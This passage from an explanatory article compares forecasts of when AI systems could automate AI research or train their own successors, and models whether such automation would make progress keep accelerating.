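Forecasters' dates are easy to confuse because they refer to several different events. Clark's date is for a frontier model that can autonomously train its own successor. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said a person would be able to tell the system to "make a better version of yourself" and it would do the rest.

OpenAI's goal is to have "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Sam Altman announced the goal in October 2025 and called it "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI now describes the researcher as a system that works under human supervision.

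The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define this as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses the same definition but is less confident about the date.

| Source | Event | Forecast or goal |
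|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model autonomously trains its successor | 30% for 2027; at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | Goal for March 2028 |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, on a naive extrapolation, if acceleration compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
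| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat below 50% for 2027 |
| Dupoux and colleagues, March 2026 | Fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks | Probably decades away |

Most of these events could happen while people still filled some of the six roles. In Clark's example, a person asks for the better version and so sets the goal. OpenAI's researcher has supervisors by definition. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher could dismiss its research staff, but its executives might still approve each release. The forecasts differ, from 2027 to "decades", partly because people are predicting different things. An automated research department could succeed without the childlike learning that Dupoux and colleagues have in mind.

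The November forecasts are not independent. Cotra, Lifland and colleagues, and Mowshowitz were all responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and two of the AI Futures forecasters commented on a draft of Cotra's article. The forecasters are a few people who follow the laboratories closely, so their agreement cannot replace a survey of AI researchers.

METR's report greatly changed some of the AI Futures team's views. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the team's most bullish member, had estimated a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the start of 2029. The team infers from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, an outcome its model had given a chance of less than 4%. A surprise that large is a reason to revise a forecast, but it also suggests the model was missing something. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and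 reached no firm conclusion.

Their methods now give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest, a median of February 2027, comes from their full model when they keep only the runs that match the November speed-up. In a typical run of this kind, AI already had the research judgement of a median researcher by September 2026. That is an inference from the model, and the NeurIPS experiment gives some reason to doubt it. The latest comes from extending the trend in how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work.

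Small choices in these extrapolations change the results a lot. Suppose AI progress was 1.2 times its old pace in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November, two figures that Lifland and colleagues use. Two curves that fit both figures give different forecasts for November 2027. If the whole factor keeps growing by the same proportion every six months, it reaches 3.4. If the excess over the old pace (0.2 in May and 0.7 in November) keeps growing by the same proportion instead, the factor reaches 9.6.

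Cotra's argument for rapid compounding is that better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI sooner. She compares a tenfold gain in labour to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. However, in her account the easy discoveries also run out, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace of progress.

Most of the forecasts describe what AI could do, but companies may choose to go more slowly. OpenAI has said that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue, as ABC News reported. Clark gives one reason for caution. If a method for keeping models to their intended goals is 99.9% reliable in each generation, its reliability falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This calculation assumes that nobody repairs the errors along the way, which is an argument for keeping human approval of new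 versions.

### Why full automation might not bring acceleration

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that AI research will get faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. That could produce a single large jump in pace, but progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement leads to a bigger one.

The three-stage loop that Davidson described makes the condition clear. Let $k_1$ be how many times research labour doubles after one step up in capability, $k_2$ how many times total research effort doubles for each doubling of labour, and $k_3$ how many steps in capability follow from each doubling of effort. One step then leads to $k = k_1 k_2 k_3$ further steps, which lead to $k^2$ more. If $k$ is below 1, the total is

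$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $k_1$ is 2 and $k_3$ is 0.8. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, $k_2$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 0.8. Each initial step of progress eventually becomes five, so progress is much faster than without the loop, but each round adds less than the one before. If labour matters more and $k_2$ is 0.7, then $k$ is 1.12 and every round adds more than the last, so full automation is compatible with either outcome.

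$k_2$ may also fall over time. Once all of a company's chips are busy, extra AI researchers can only wait for them or design better experiments to run on them. The loop could therefore speed up for a while and then slow down.

Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen all three stages by different amounts. The first looks much stronger than he had believed, because research labour grew a great deal while Anthropic's capability index rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress. The third looks somewhat stronger, because part of the speed-up in late 2025 seems to have happened because progress got easier. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the faster progress has more reason to raise their estimate of the third stage, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew much faster.

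He changed his mind least about the second stage. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But limited computing power could still cap the pace of progress at several times today's. Some better training methods may also work only at larger scales, and researchers could not discover those until their company bought more chips.

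An earlier report from Forethought, which also published Davidson's analysis, was more optimistic about the loop as a whole. It found that AI software had probably been improving faster than the number of researchers had been growing. The report therefore argued that if AI took over the research, it could create dramatically better systems within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. But researchers also had more and more chips to experiment with over those years, so some of the progress that the comparison credits to people may have come from the chips. The report itself names fixed computing power as a major obstacle.

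Davidson now considers accelerating progress more likely than he did before METR's report, but says it "could still go either way". Even without acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress much faster than it is today.
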